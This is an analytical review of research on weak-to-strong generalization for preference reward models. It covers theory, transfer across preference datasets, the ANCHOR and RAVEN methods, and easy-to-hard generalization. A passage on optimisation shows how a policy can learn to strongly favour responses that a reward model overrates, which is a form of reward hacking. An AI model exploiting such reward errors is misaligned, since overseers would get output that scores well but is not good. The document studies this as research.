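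Preference training uses cross-entropy, so the squared-loss result does not cover it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to cross-entropy under two conditions. The student must minimise the KL divergence with its own prediction in the first position, whereas ordinary training puts the supervisor's label there. It must also average many classifiers, because a single logistic layer does not give a convex set. However, Charikar and colleagues found that gain still followed misfit in three simulations with non-convex sets, so the convexity condition may be stricter than necessary.

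The extension also guarantees only a lower loss, not a better ranking. If a supervisor gives the better response a probability of 0.01 and its student gives it 0.4, the loss on that pair falls from 4.6 to 0.9. Both models still rank the worse response higher, so pairwise accuracy is unchanged.

### Easy signals, hard signals and overfitting

Neither theory describes the training process. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) came closer by tracing expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern and a harder one that only the student can learn. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the harder pattern from the labelled examples.

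Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that gradient descent can produce this effect in a small artificial problem. Each input contains a patch of random noise and two signals related to its label. The supervisor is a linear network that learns easy signals but can only guess when both signals are hard. The student is a two-layer network that could in principle classify every input correctly.

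What happens depends on how much data the student gets. When data are scarce, it memorises noise until it fits every label, wrong ones included. This can be harmless. The student still classifies new inputs well if the following quantity is large enough:

n × b² × h⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

Here n is the number of training examples, b the share with both an easy and a hard signal, h the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension of the input. Below a similar threshold, overfitting is harmful, and the student's error stays above a fixed fraction of the share of inputs with only hard signals. If b is halved, the student needs four times as much data.

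With abundant data, the student learns both signals before it memorises much noise. Early in training, it gives the true answer on every training example, even those the supervisor mislabelled. In simulations, accuracy then fell with further training to around the supervisor's level or lower. Oh and colleagues attribute this fall to the growing influence of the mislabelled examples once the student has fitted the rest, but they do not prove it. The pattern resembles the decline of OpenAI's larger reward models during a single pass through the data.

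They also tried altered images of handwritten digits, some of them very faint. With 500 training images, the student averaged 84.6%, against 86.1% for its supervisor. The student beat its supervisor by 2.4 points with 1,000 images, but by only 0.7 with 2,500. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of up to 4 points, so the rise and fall is only suggestive.

The artificial problem is less difficult than preference data in one way, because an easy signal, where present, always points to the correct label. The supervisor therefore makes mistakes mostly on examples without an easy signal, and it never learns an easy rule that is sometimes wrong.

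*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closer to preference training because its student is a reward model. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the space of prompts and responses. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace but has not identified it. The student then finds a task's direction using scores from a weak model that specialises in that task. The number of examples the student needs depends on the size of the subspace, not the size of the whole space.

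This supports the idea that weak supervision draws out knowledge the student already has, but it doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the supervisor's error limits how accurately the student can find the direction. The student surpasses its supervisor by keeping what it knew about other tasks.

Awano and Suzuki prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the true scores for the target task can destroy such knowledge when the tasks are similar. But their two training methods use different inputs, and only the weakly supervised one transforms the scores before learning from them, so its advantage cannot be attributed to weak supervision alone. The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network, and the student learns from scores rather than choices between responses.

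### Random flips and a preference for length

Consider two supervisors that are each right 80% of the time, one with random errors and one with systematic ones.

Start with random errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as treating choices as noisy reflections of hidden strengths, so some disagreement between labels is expected. Suppose careful judges would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. The score margin is then log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. A wins if it won originally and the label stayed, or if it lost and the label flipped:

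0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

The margin falls to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, but A still scores higher. The order of any pair stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

The noise still weakens preferences. A 55% preference becomes 53%, and telling it apart from a tie takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. Large margins also shrink more than small ones, and no margin can exceed 1.39, however much better one response is. For A and B, halving the margin has about the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty β, so the policy still favours A, but less strongly.

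An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted, though slightly less cleanly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. Bradley-Terry noise is comparatively mild because it mostly affects pairs with similar rewards.

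A supervisor might always prefer the longer response. The longer response is better in 80% of the training pairs but only 50% of the pairs in deployment, perhaps because users have started asking simple questions that need short answers. We can compare a student that copies the length rule with one that judges quality perfectly.

| | Copies the length rule | Judges quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor on training pairs | 100% | 80% |
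| Correct on training pairs | 80% | 100% |
| Correct on deployment pairs | 50% | 100% |

The training loss favours the wrong student, the copier, which can bring its loss close to zero. The quality judge's lowest possible loss is 0.50 per pair, which it reaches by being 80% confident each time. If the label errors were random flips, the quality judge would still agree with only 80% of the labels, but no rule could predict the flips on new pairs, so judging quality would be the best available strategy.

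Checking the copier against trusted labels on a hundred training pairs would expose it, because it would get about 20 wrong. Checking it against more of the supervisor's labels would not help, since it would again agree with all of them.

The inequality of Charikar and colleagues still holds for the copier, but it guarantees no gain. If the student can represent length, its best fit to the supervisor is the supervisor's own rule, so the misfit is zero, and the guaranteed gain is zero too. Lang and colleagues' approach is more promising. If neighbours include shorter and longer versions of the same response, the length rule is not robust, and a training method that rewarded robustness could steer the student away from it. Ordinary preference training has no term that rewards robustness. Stopping early would help only if the student learned quality before length.

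### Five premises behind the move to preferences

Given these results, the case for expecting success on classification to carry over to preference training depends on five premises:

1. The student already represents the property that the labels are meant to capture.
2. That property is easier for it to learn than the supervisor's errors.
3. The errors are inconsistent, so they do not add up to a rule.
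4. The test data resemble the training data.
5. Nothing is optimised against the trained model.

A student can improve somewhat even if some of these conditions hold only roughly. But all five are harder to meet with preference data, and the last fails by design once a policy is trained on the reward model.

A pretrained model very likely represents whether a film review is positive. Whether it represents the criterion behind a particular set of preference labels is less clear. A choice between two responses combines accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, and how much each counts depends on the instructions and the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a single underlying score among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. A student might represent accuracy, tone and the other qualities and still have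 to learn their relative importance from the weak supervisor. The realisability assumption excludes this problem, as does the assumption that pretraining has already found the right subspace.

Preference data also contain properties that a student can learn more easily than the desired one. Response length is visible in every pair, whereas a false claim about a drug appears in only a few and takes knowledge to recognise. In Oh and colleagues' model, a student learns a signal faster if it is stronger and more frequent, and length would often be both. The way companies collect comparisons may make this worse. If both responses come from the same model, they may be nearly equal in quality but differ clearly in length or format, which leaves a supervisor that favours longer responses with little other basis for its choice. Zhao also warns that pairs that are too similar can produce noisy labels.

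Whether the errors are inconsistent depends on the supervisor and on what the student's features capture. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a common method to label new preference pairs, in which a weak reward model scores both responses and the higher-scoring one is marked as preferred. The same pair always gets the same label. Lang and colleagues stress that because a weak model's errors are fixed in this way, standard theories of random label noise do not apply. However, the student may not be able to learn a fixed error. If the error comes from a peculiarity of a small network that the student's features do not capture, it will act as noise in the student's training. Habits that people share, such as favouring confident answers, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions, are more worrying because a strong language model can recognise a confident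 tone.

Most of these guarantees concern inputs like those the student trained on. In the earlier example, both kinds of answer deserved 4, the supervisor gave them 4 and 6, and the student halved the average squared error by giving both 5. But if only the first kind appears in deployment, the supervisor makes no errors, while the student is off by 1 every time. Coverage expansion can reach unlabelled inputs, but only if they have labelled neighbours, and paraphrasing a question about dogs won't produce one about human prescriptions. Preference data are especially vulnerable to this problem because assistants receive such varied requests, and because a change in prompts can also change which qualities go together, as it did with length.

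Classification experiments end when the student has answered the test questions, but a reward model may go on to be used to train a policy. Even if the reward model's average error is small, the policy can learn to strongly favour the responses it overrates. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly, except that it overrates one in a thousand by five points, and suppose all the responses are equally good. The mean squared error is only 0.025. With β at 1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective would write the overrated responses about 13% of the time instead of 0.1%, and with β at 0.5, about 96% of the time.

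## Reward models tested on preference datasets they never saw

Theory guarantees little when the test data differ from the training data, so we need experiments to learn how reward models behave. In May 2026, Le and colleagues trained reward models on a weak supervisor's labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. They conclude that such models can look successful on familiar data and still transfer poorly. The models lost a lot of accuracy on new datasets, but most of that loss also occurred when models were trained on trusted labels.

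### Six datasets and twelve students

Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness.

| Dataset | Pairs with weak labels | Test pairs | Average preferred response | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 57,698 | 2,332 | 56 tokens | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 8,854 | 915 | 389 tokens | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 26,874 | 1,728 | 275 tokens | 56% |
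| Anthropic Harmless | 21,127 | 2,298 | 38 tokens | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13,437 | 1,222 | 82 tokens | 38% |
| RAIL | 3,931 | 973 | 47 tokens | 34% |

On each dataset, a Llama model with one billion parameters supervised one with eight billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with eight billion, giving twelve students in total. Each student was evaluated on the test set from its own dataset and on those from the other two datasets in its category, which gave 24 transfers between datasets. No helpfulness model was tested on harmlessness data, or vice versa.

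The supervisors labelled only prompts from the dataset they had trained on, and neither model saw any examples from the new dataset before the test. The experiment therefore involves deployment shift without labelling shift.

Meta had already trained the Llama students to follow instructions, whereas OpenAI used base models in 2023. Some of the Llama students' ability to recognise good answers may therefore have come from earlier training on much better feedback than their weak supervisors could give.

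### Scores for transfer

Le and colleagues report three scores besides PGR, all in percentage points of pairwise accuracy:

- Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they trained on.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is the same difference on a new dataset.
- Net transfer score (NTS) is AOG minus any accuracy the student lost to its supervisor on the original dataset.

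For example, the confidence loss, which lets a student rely on its own predictions, left the Llama student 2.12 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 (WRG = −2.12) and 8.06 points above it on Anthropic Helpful (AOG = 8.06). NTS is therefore 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94. If the student hadn't scored below its supervisor on HelpSteer3, NTS would equal AOG.

Whether that deduction makes sense depends on how developers will use the model. If they will use it only on the new kind of prompt, its accuracy on the old kind hardly matters.

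Gains over a supervisor can also be misleading when the supervisor is very poor. With plain training, the Llama student from HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Its AOG is positive because its supervisor scored 53.0%, but both scores are close to guessing. The preferred response is the longer one in about 59% of pairs, so always picking the longer response would beat both.

### Most gains over the supervisor survived

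Students given plain training on the weak labels beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers to new datasets. The other two were a tie and a loss of 0.04 points. On their own datasets, the students did so in only 9 of 12 cases. Their average gain was 2.43 points on new datasets, compared with 1.20 on their own.

With plain training, students that gained on the familiar test usually gained on new datasets too. The nine students that beat their supervisors on the familiar test gained in 17 of their 18 transfers and tied in the other. The students that lost to their supervisors on familiar data still gained in five of six transfers. Even a Qwen student that Le and colleagues cite as an example of weak transfer gained 0.52 points on RAIL, or about five test pairs, compared with 1.48 points on Anthropic Harmless.

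The argument for fragility is based on the distance to the ceiling. Students were on average 1.01 points below it on familiar data and 6.37 points below it on new data. But the two ceilings are different models. On familiar data, the ceiling is the strong model trained on trusted labels from the student's own dataset. On new data, it is the strong model trained on trusted labels from the new dataset, which the student has never seen. For example, a student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful is compared with a model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

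To separate the effect of the new data from that of the weak labels, the researchers also tested strong models trained on trusted labels from the student's own dataset. These models were 5.22 points below the ceiling on new data. Weak labels account for the remaining 1.15 points.

| Average points below the ceiling | Familiar dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 2.21 | 8.81 |
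| Strong student, weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| Same strong model, trusted labels from the student's dataset | 0 | 5.22 |

Weak labels therefore cost about one point in both cases. By another measure, the student did slightly better away from home. Training on trusted labels from the student's dataset would have improved on the supervisor by 2.21 points on familiar data, and the student achieved 54% of that. On new data, it achieved 68% of a possible 3.59 points. These ratios use average gains, which avoids the tiny denominators that produced PGR values above 1,000% for individual datasets. (The largest, about 4,200%, is a gain of 3.36 points divided by a gap of 0.08.)

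Better supervision would therefore have closed less than a fifth of the average gap on new datasets. The rest of the gap comes from training on one dataset's preferences and testing on another's.

### Uneven results behind the averages

The gap on new data averaged 9.7 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low partly because students trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the PKU-SafeRLHF ceiling, in one case by 6.4 points. That ceiling, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on PKU's own trusted labels, scored 89.3% on the PKU test. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama supervisor from RAIL, trained on about 4,000 pairs, scored 93.6%. It isn't clear why the ceiling was so easy to beat, but this makes it a poor upper bound. Without the four transfers to PKU, the overall average gap on new data rises from 6.4 to 8.5 points.

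Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. On HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though comparisons between two models on the same pairs are usually more precise. The researchers ran three random seeds and report standard deviations of at most 0.77 points, but about two fifths of those standard deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance across so many models and datasets. It seems safer to rely on the consistent direction of the results, although 24 transfers between six datasets are far from independent.

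Le and colleagues also tried two published alternatives to plain training. The confidence loss gained 2.53 points on new datasets, hardly more than plain training, and only 0.65 on familiar ones. It beat plain training in 9 of the 24 transfers, sometimes by a large margin. On this evidence, the loss that worked well for OpenAI's classification tasks does not make preference learning more robust. However, the students were at most eight times the size of their supervisors, and OpenAI's large improvements came from much larger size gaps.

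In SEAM, the other alternative, the strong model writes principles and reasons for judging each pair, and the weak model then chooses the label. On familiar data, SEAM's students averaged 6.5 points below their supervisors. On new data, they gained 0.8 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 10 points to a loss of almost 11.

One of SEAM's successes may help explain what goes wrong in transfer. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 67.6% with SEAM and 59.4% with plain training. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's trusted labels scored only 58.4%. Since even the model trained on trusted labels scored lower, the two datasets probably reflect somewhat different preferences. The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

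### Keeping the student close to its pretrained features

Le and colleagues suspect instead that the pretrained strong model may have internal features useful for judging many kinds of responses, and that training on one dataset may shift these features towards that dataset's peculiarities. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises this shift.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before training and runs every response through both models. The distance D for a response is the squared difference between the two models' hidden states, averaged over the response's tokens and over the numbers in each state. The loss on a pair with responses A and B is

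preference loss + λ × (D(A) + D(B))

The preference loss is the usual one for imitating the supervisor's probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. D excludes prompt tokens. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that it restricts internal features rather than a policy's output probabilities. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and developers can discard it afterwards.

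The researchers tried anchor strengths (λ) of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on HelpSteer3 with the Llama models, chose 0.0001 based on accuracy on that dataset's validation pairs, and kept it for every other setting. In three settings where they compared all three strengths, the weakest anchor was best or tied for best on every test. At that strength, if every number in the hidden states moved by 10, the penalty would be 0.02, while the preference loss of a student that guesses is about 0.7. Since 0.0001 was the smallest value they tried, an even weaker anchor might work better.

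The penalty acted on the last layer, just before the part that outputs the score. Anchoring two earlier layers instead, one halfway and one three quarters of the way through the network, gave lower accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, often by small margins.

ANCHOR's students gained 3.4 points over their supervisors on new datasets, about one point more than students with plain training. On familiar datasets, the gain was 2.3 points, again about one point more. They beat plain training in 17 of the 24 transfers. (This count uses the full accuracy results. The summary scores differ from them in several places, by up to 0.9 points.)

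Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other methods. Many of these comparisons are effectively duplicates, because they include both AOG and NTS for every transfer, and the two are identical whenever the student hasn't lost accuracy on its own dataset.

The paper also attributes only 0.23 points of ANCHOR's remaining gap on new data to weak labels, compared with 1.15 for plain training. But it doesn't include a ceiling model, one trained on trusted labels, that also uses the anchor. The anchor might improve that model too, in which case weak labels would account for more than 0.23 points. When OpenAI tested generative fine-tuning, it avoided this problem by applying the method to its ceiling model as well.

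ANCHOR failed outright only for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. This student scored 2.6 points below both its supervisor and the student with plain training, and no setting of ANCHOR's strength or layer fixed this. The failure would be expected if the two datasets reflect different preferences, since preserving features doesn't give the model information about which preferences apply.

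### Simpler ways to limit training

Much of ANCHOR's benefit might come from changing the model less, which other methods can do with less compute. Le and colleagues tested several of these methods with the Llama student from HelpSteer3. All their models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The controls included scaling the LoRA update to 75%, stopping training early, halving the rank of the added weights, and L2-SP, which penalises changes to the weights instead of the hidden states.

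| Gain over the supervisor, in points | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Update scaled to 75% | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller LoRA | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP, medium strength | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| L2-SP, weakest | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
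| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All the controls helped on new data, which supports the idea that plain training changes the model too much. ANCHOR had the best balance, but the confidence loss came within 0.3 points of it on both new datasets. This setting is also unusually favourable to ANCHOR, because its 6.7-point lead over plain training on Anthropic Helpful is the largest of all 24 transfers. With Qwen on the same dataset, early stopping and the smaller LoRA did worse than plain training on all three tests, so limiting training does not reliably help in itself.

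Measurements of the hidden states only partly fit the researchers' explanation. Training changed the hidden states most in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced the change. However, the strongest anchor kept them closest to the pretrained model's but gave worse accuracy than the weakest one, so learning the task evidently requires some change.

They also froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and used trusted labels to fit a linear probe to their hidden states. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe scored 55.1% with features from the plainly trained student and 60.0% with features from the ANCHOR student. On HelpSteer3 itself, it scored 71.1% and 75.2%. ANCHOR's features seem to hold more accessible information about preferences. But on HelpSteer3 the students themselves scored higher than the probes, at 75.7% and 77.6%. In OpenAI's classification experiment, students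 seemed to hold information that their answers didn't reflect, but these probes give no sign of that for preferences.

### Choosing the best of four responses

In a small further test, closer to how developers use reward models, the Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Trained on | Plain training | Confidence loss | ANCHOR |
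|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.2% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 53.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

ANCHOR's average advantage over plain training was 2.2 points, much smaller than the effect of unfamiliar data. With plain training, reward models trained on the other two datasets picked the best response about nine percentage points less often than the one trained on UltraFeedback, although their pairwise accuracy was only six or seven points lower. Picking the best response requires several correct comparisons, so pairwise errors can add up.

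Selecting from four existing responses is still a much milder test than training a policy, which Le and colleagues leave to future work.

### Trusted labels and the wrong lesson

Older work on ordinary reward models is relevant if most of the performance loss on new datasets also occurs with trusted labels. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to test how such models generalise. They trained LLaMA reward models, mostly with 30 billion parameters, on pairs where one response clearly follows an instruction better than the other. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

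The models did well when the test data was simply far from the training data. A reward model trained on Python programming reached 84% on questions about US history, which is 87% of the score it could reach after training on history questions. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

Other distribution shifts tested for specific mistakes. In one dataset, the instructions offer the responder $100 for disobeying them, and models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher. These models also tended to score common human misconceptions higher, and to score accurate answers higher even when the instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one. Larger models did no better on these tests on average.

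Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to judge something that usually accompanies instruction-following, apparently a resemblance to the sort of helpful person who appears in internet text, rather than instruction-following itself. One piece of evidence comes from a simple rule that needs no preference training and picks whichever response is more predictable to the language model. The trained reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%. The researchers tested whether the models had learned predictability itself as a shortcut from the training data, but found little support for that. They suspect that features common in pretraining are easier to learn.

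This complicates the case for ANCHOR. Staying close to pretrained features should help when those features are better than the new dataset's peculiarities, but it might also preserve the bias towards internet-like text. Le and colleagues' six datasets weren't designed to detect that bias, so ANCHOR's gains on them don't show whether it does.

The researchers then made a benchmark from 15 varied distribution shifts that standard training handled badly. In one, the model is trained on comparisons between poor responses and tested on comparisons between good ones. A reward model faces a similar shift once its policy improves. In another, the better response is shorter in the training pairs and longer in the test pairs.

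LoRA training had the highest accuracy of seven methods when the training and test data matched, at 94%, but it did little better than the predictability rule on the 15 shifts. Mass Mean Shift, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates good responses from bad ones, scored only 86% on matching data but did best on the shifts. Even so, it did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on 6 of them.

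The models are old and the shifts are deliberately hard, but the results show that in-distribution accuracy can predict transfer poorly even without weak labels. Newer benchmarks such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 can further test reward models on unfamiliar pairs.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers could collect correct labels for easy problems and hope that the model generalises to hard ones, instead of having a weak supervisor label the hard problems badly. Two papers from early 2024 made training on easy problems look promising.

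In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the tasks were science questions, trivia and school mathematics. The researchers compared models given easy training examples with models given hard ones, testing both on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, with an untrained model as the baseline:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

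Unlike PGR, this measure turns negative if the easy examples make the model worse. Models trained on easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap. In an experiment with science questions, hard examples were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard data.

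Recovery was still lower when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions was wider. For college-level science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues think a few examples draw out knowledge the model already has, rather than teach it anything new. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

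In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and tested them on levels 4 and 5. Some of the reward models scored every step of a solution, not just its answer. Using the reward models to weight votes among many sampled solutions gave better results than a simple majority vote, and the improvement was greater on hard problems. In a similar test on programming problems, using the reward model to pick one of several programs also improved results.

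They then trained policies and tested them on 500 problems. The counts below, for policies with seven billion parameters, correspond to the published percentages.

| Starting data and training | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 67 | 32 |
| PPO on easy questions, checking final answers only | 100 | 37 |
| PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 108 | 39 |
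| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy questions, checking final answers only | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Repeated DPO on easy questions, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Repeated DPO on all questions, with the reward model | 118 | 28 |

PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions, from which the researchers used only the easy part.

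Nearly all of the improvement in total score came from easy problems, although Sun and colleagues present these results as evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems can improve a policy on hard ones. On hard problems, the policies solved seven more in one case and three more in the other, and most of the seven came without the reward model. Adding hard questions to DPO training made the policy considerably worse. There is much stronger evidence that these reward models can choose among solutions to hard problems than that they can train a policy to produce them.

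Newer studies report weaker generalisation across large differences in difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates a question's difficulty from which test-takers (here, models) answer it correctly. Generalisation fell significantly as the distance between training and test levels grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

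*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems helped on harder ones, except with plain supervised fine-tuning. When the procedure stayed the same but the problem was represented differently, transfer was close to zero or negative.

Transfer between preference datasets may resemble a change in representation more than a change in difficulty. A harder mathematics problem still has a correct answer, and a model can apply the same standard to it. Moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful changes the form of the conversations and possibly the standard as well, so tests that vary only difficulty probably understate how hard this transfer is.

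### The reward implied by a DPO policy

All these results concern reward models that output a score. A DPO policy also implies a reward for every response, so researchers can test it on preference pairs in the same way.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, using Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. On familiar data, the two performed about equally, with the ordinary reward model winning 52% of the comparisons. On new datasets, it won more than 90%. Across five shifted settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

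In two of the settings, the researchers changed one thing at a time, which Le and colleagues' datasets do not allow. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. They changed the responses by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and having Llama 3 models write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. DPO's implicit reward did worse in both settings. Some of the new answers came from a Llama model after several rounds of DPO, so the second test roughly approximates optimisation shift, although that model had not been optimised against the rewards being tested.

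One possible reason is that a DPO model scores whole responses using the probabilities it assigns to them, which ties its ability to rank responses to its ability to generate them. An ordinary reward model only has to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma policy with DPO, had it write responses to a different set of prompts, ranked these with one of the two rewards and trained it again. They measured how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. The rate was 10.1% after the first DPO training. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

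This result comes from one small policy on one benchmark, and all the original labels were trusted. A DPO policy trained on weak labels would also be exposed to the supervisor's mistakes. Le and colleagues found that weak labels led to a drop of only about one extra point on new datasets, but they tested ordinary reward models, and the finding may not hold for such a policy.

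## Supervisors that label unfamiliar prompts

The supervisors in Le and colleagues' experiment labelled prompts from the dataset they had trained on, and only the test prompts were new. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tried the reverse in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, published at NeurIPS in 2025. Their supervisors labelled data unlike their own training data, while each student was tested on the kind of data it had learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues compare this to a radiologist used to one machine's scans having to label scans from another.

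This labelling shift often left the student worse than its supervisor on image tasks, but seemed to do almost no harm on preference tasks. There are reasons to doubt that comparison.

### Source, tuning and target data

Jeon and colleagues distinguish three sets of data. The supervisor learns from trusted labels on the source data and then labels the tuning data, on which the student trains. All the models take their test on the target data. In OpenAI's main experiments all three came from the same distribution. Here the tuning and target data match each other, but the source data differ from both. The size of the shift for a model f is the rise in its average loss R:

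ΔR(f) = R_tuning(f) − R_source(f)

The ceiling trains on trusted labels for the tuning data, so its advantage over the supervisor comes from familiarity with that data as well as from size. This widens the gap between their scores, which is PGR's denominator. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, the supervisor scored 56.3% and the ceiling 64.0%. The student gained 5.7 points over the supervisor, a PGR of 74%. On photographs with one kind of added noise, the supervisor scored 4.2% and the ceiling 37.1%, so the same gain would have given a PGR of 17%. A lower PGR under shift therefore doesn't always mean that the student gained less, though a negative PGR does mean that it scored below its supervisor.

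The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with effects such as blur, fog and noise. The supervisor was AlexNet, which OpenAI had also used, and the student was a newer vision model. The 11 negative results are averages over two versions of the experiment. One used the published AlexNet and had 6 negative results, and the other retrained its last layer and had 14. Several of the 11 averages are barely below zero, and even on the worst corruption the student scored less than two points below its supervisor. But without the shift it had scored almost six points above its supervisor, so the change was large.

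The student did best where the supervisor still recognised a fair number of images. With altered colour saturation, the published AlexNet labelled 46% of images correctly and PGR was 44%. With the kind of noise mentioned above, AlexNet labelled only 4% correctly, so the student had little correct supervision to learn from.

Plain training also did poorly under real changes of setting, with PGRs of 4% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, 2% on tissue images from new hospitals and −1% on satellite images from a different period.

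### How RAVEN combines several supervisors

Weak models that performed about equally on familiar data often differed considerably on unfamiliar data. Some of them would therefore make better supervisors than others, if one could tell which. RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) tries to find out during the student's training, without using trusted labels:

1. Train several weak models, usually three, on the source data with different random seeds, and have each one label the tuning data.
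2. Pick out the "easy" examples on which all the supervisors agree. Train the student on these for a while, giving every supervisor equal weight.
3. Bring in the remaining examples. The label for an example x is now θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + θ₃f₃(x), where f₁(x) is the first supervisor's prediction and θ₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. After each batch of examples, adjust the student and the weights so that the student's predictions and the combined labels come closer together. The supervisors themselves stay fixed.

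Step 2 includes a warm-up because an untrained student's guesses are poor. If the weights could change from the start, the easiest way to reduce the loss might be to favour whichever supervisor happened to match those guesses.

Across the three realistic image datasets, plain training with one supervisor averaged 46.8%. An equal-weight ensemble of three supervisors raised this to 49.8%, adding the warm-up raised it to 50.5%, and the full method reached 52.0%. Averaging several supervisors therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement over plain training. The three ceilings averaged about 84%, so most of the gap to them remained.

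RAVEN recovered much more of the gap on text. In one experiment on Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, it raised PGR from 30% to 86%. The supervisor and ceiling were only 4.4 points apart, so accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, from 67.7% to 70.2%.

### How the weights find the best supervisor, or miss it

Suppose the student stays fixed for a moment and only the weights can change. Let C₁ be the average cross-entropy between the first supervisor's labels and the student's predictions, with C₂ and C₃ defined in the same way. The loss is then

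θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + θ₃C₃

If the three values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the loss is lowest when the first supervisor has all the weight. The weights therefore move towards the supervisor that the student already agrees with most. If the student has learned something close to the truth during the warm-up, this supervisor will tend to be the most accurate.

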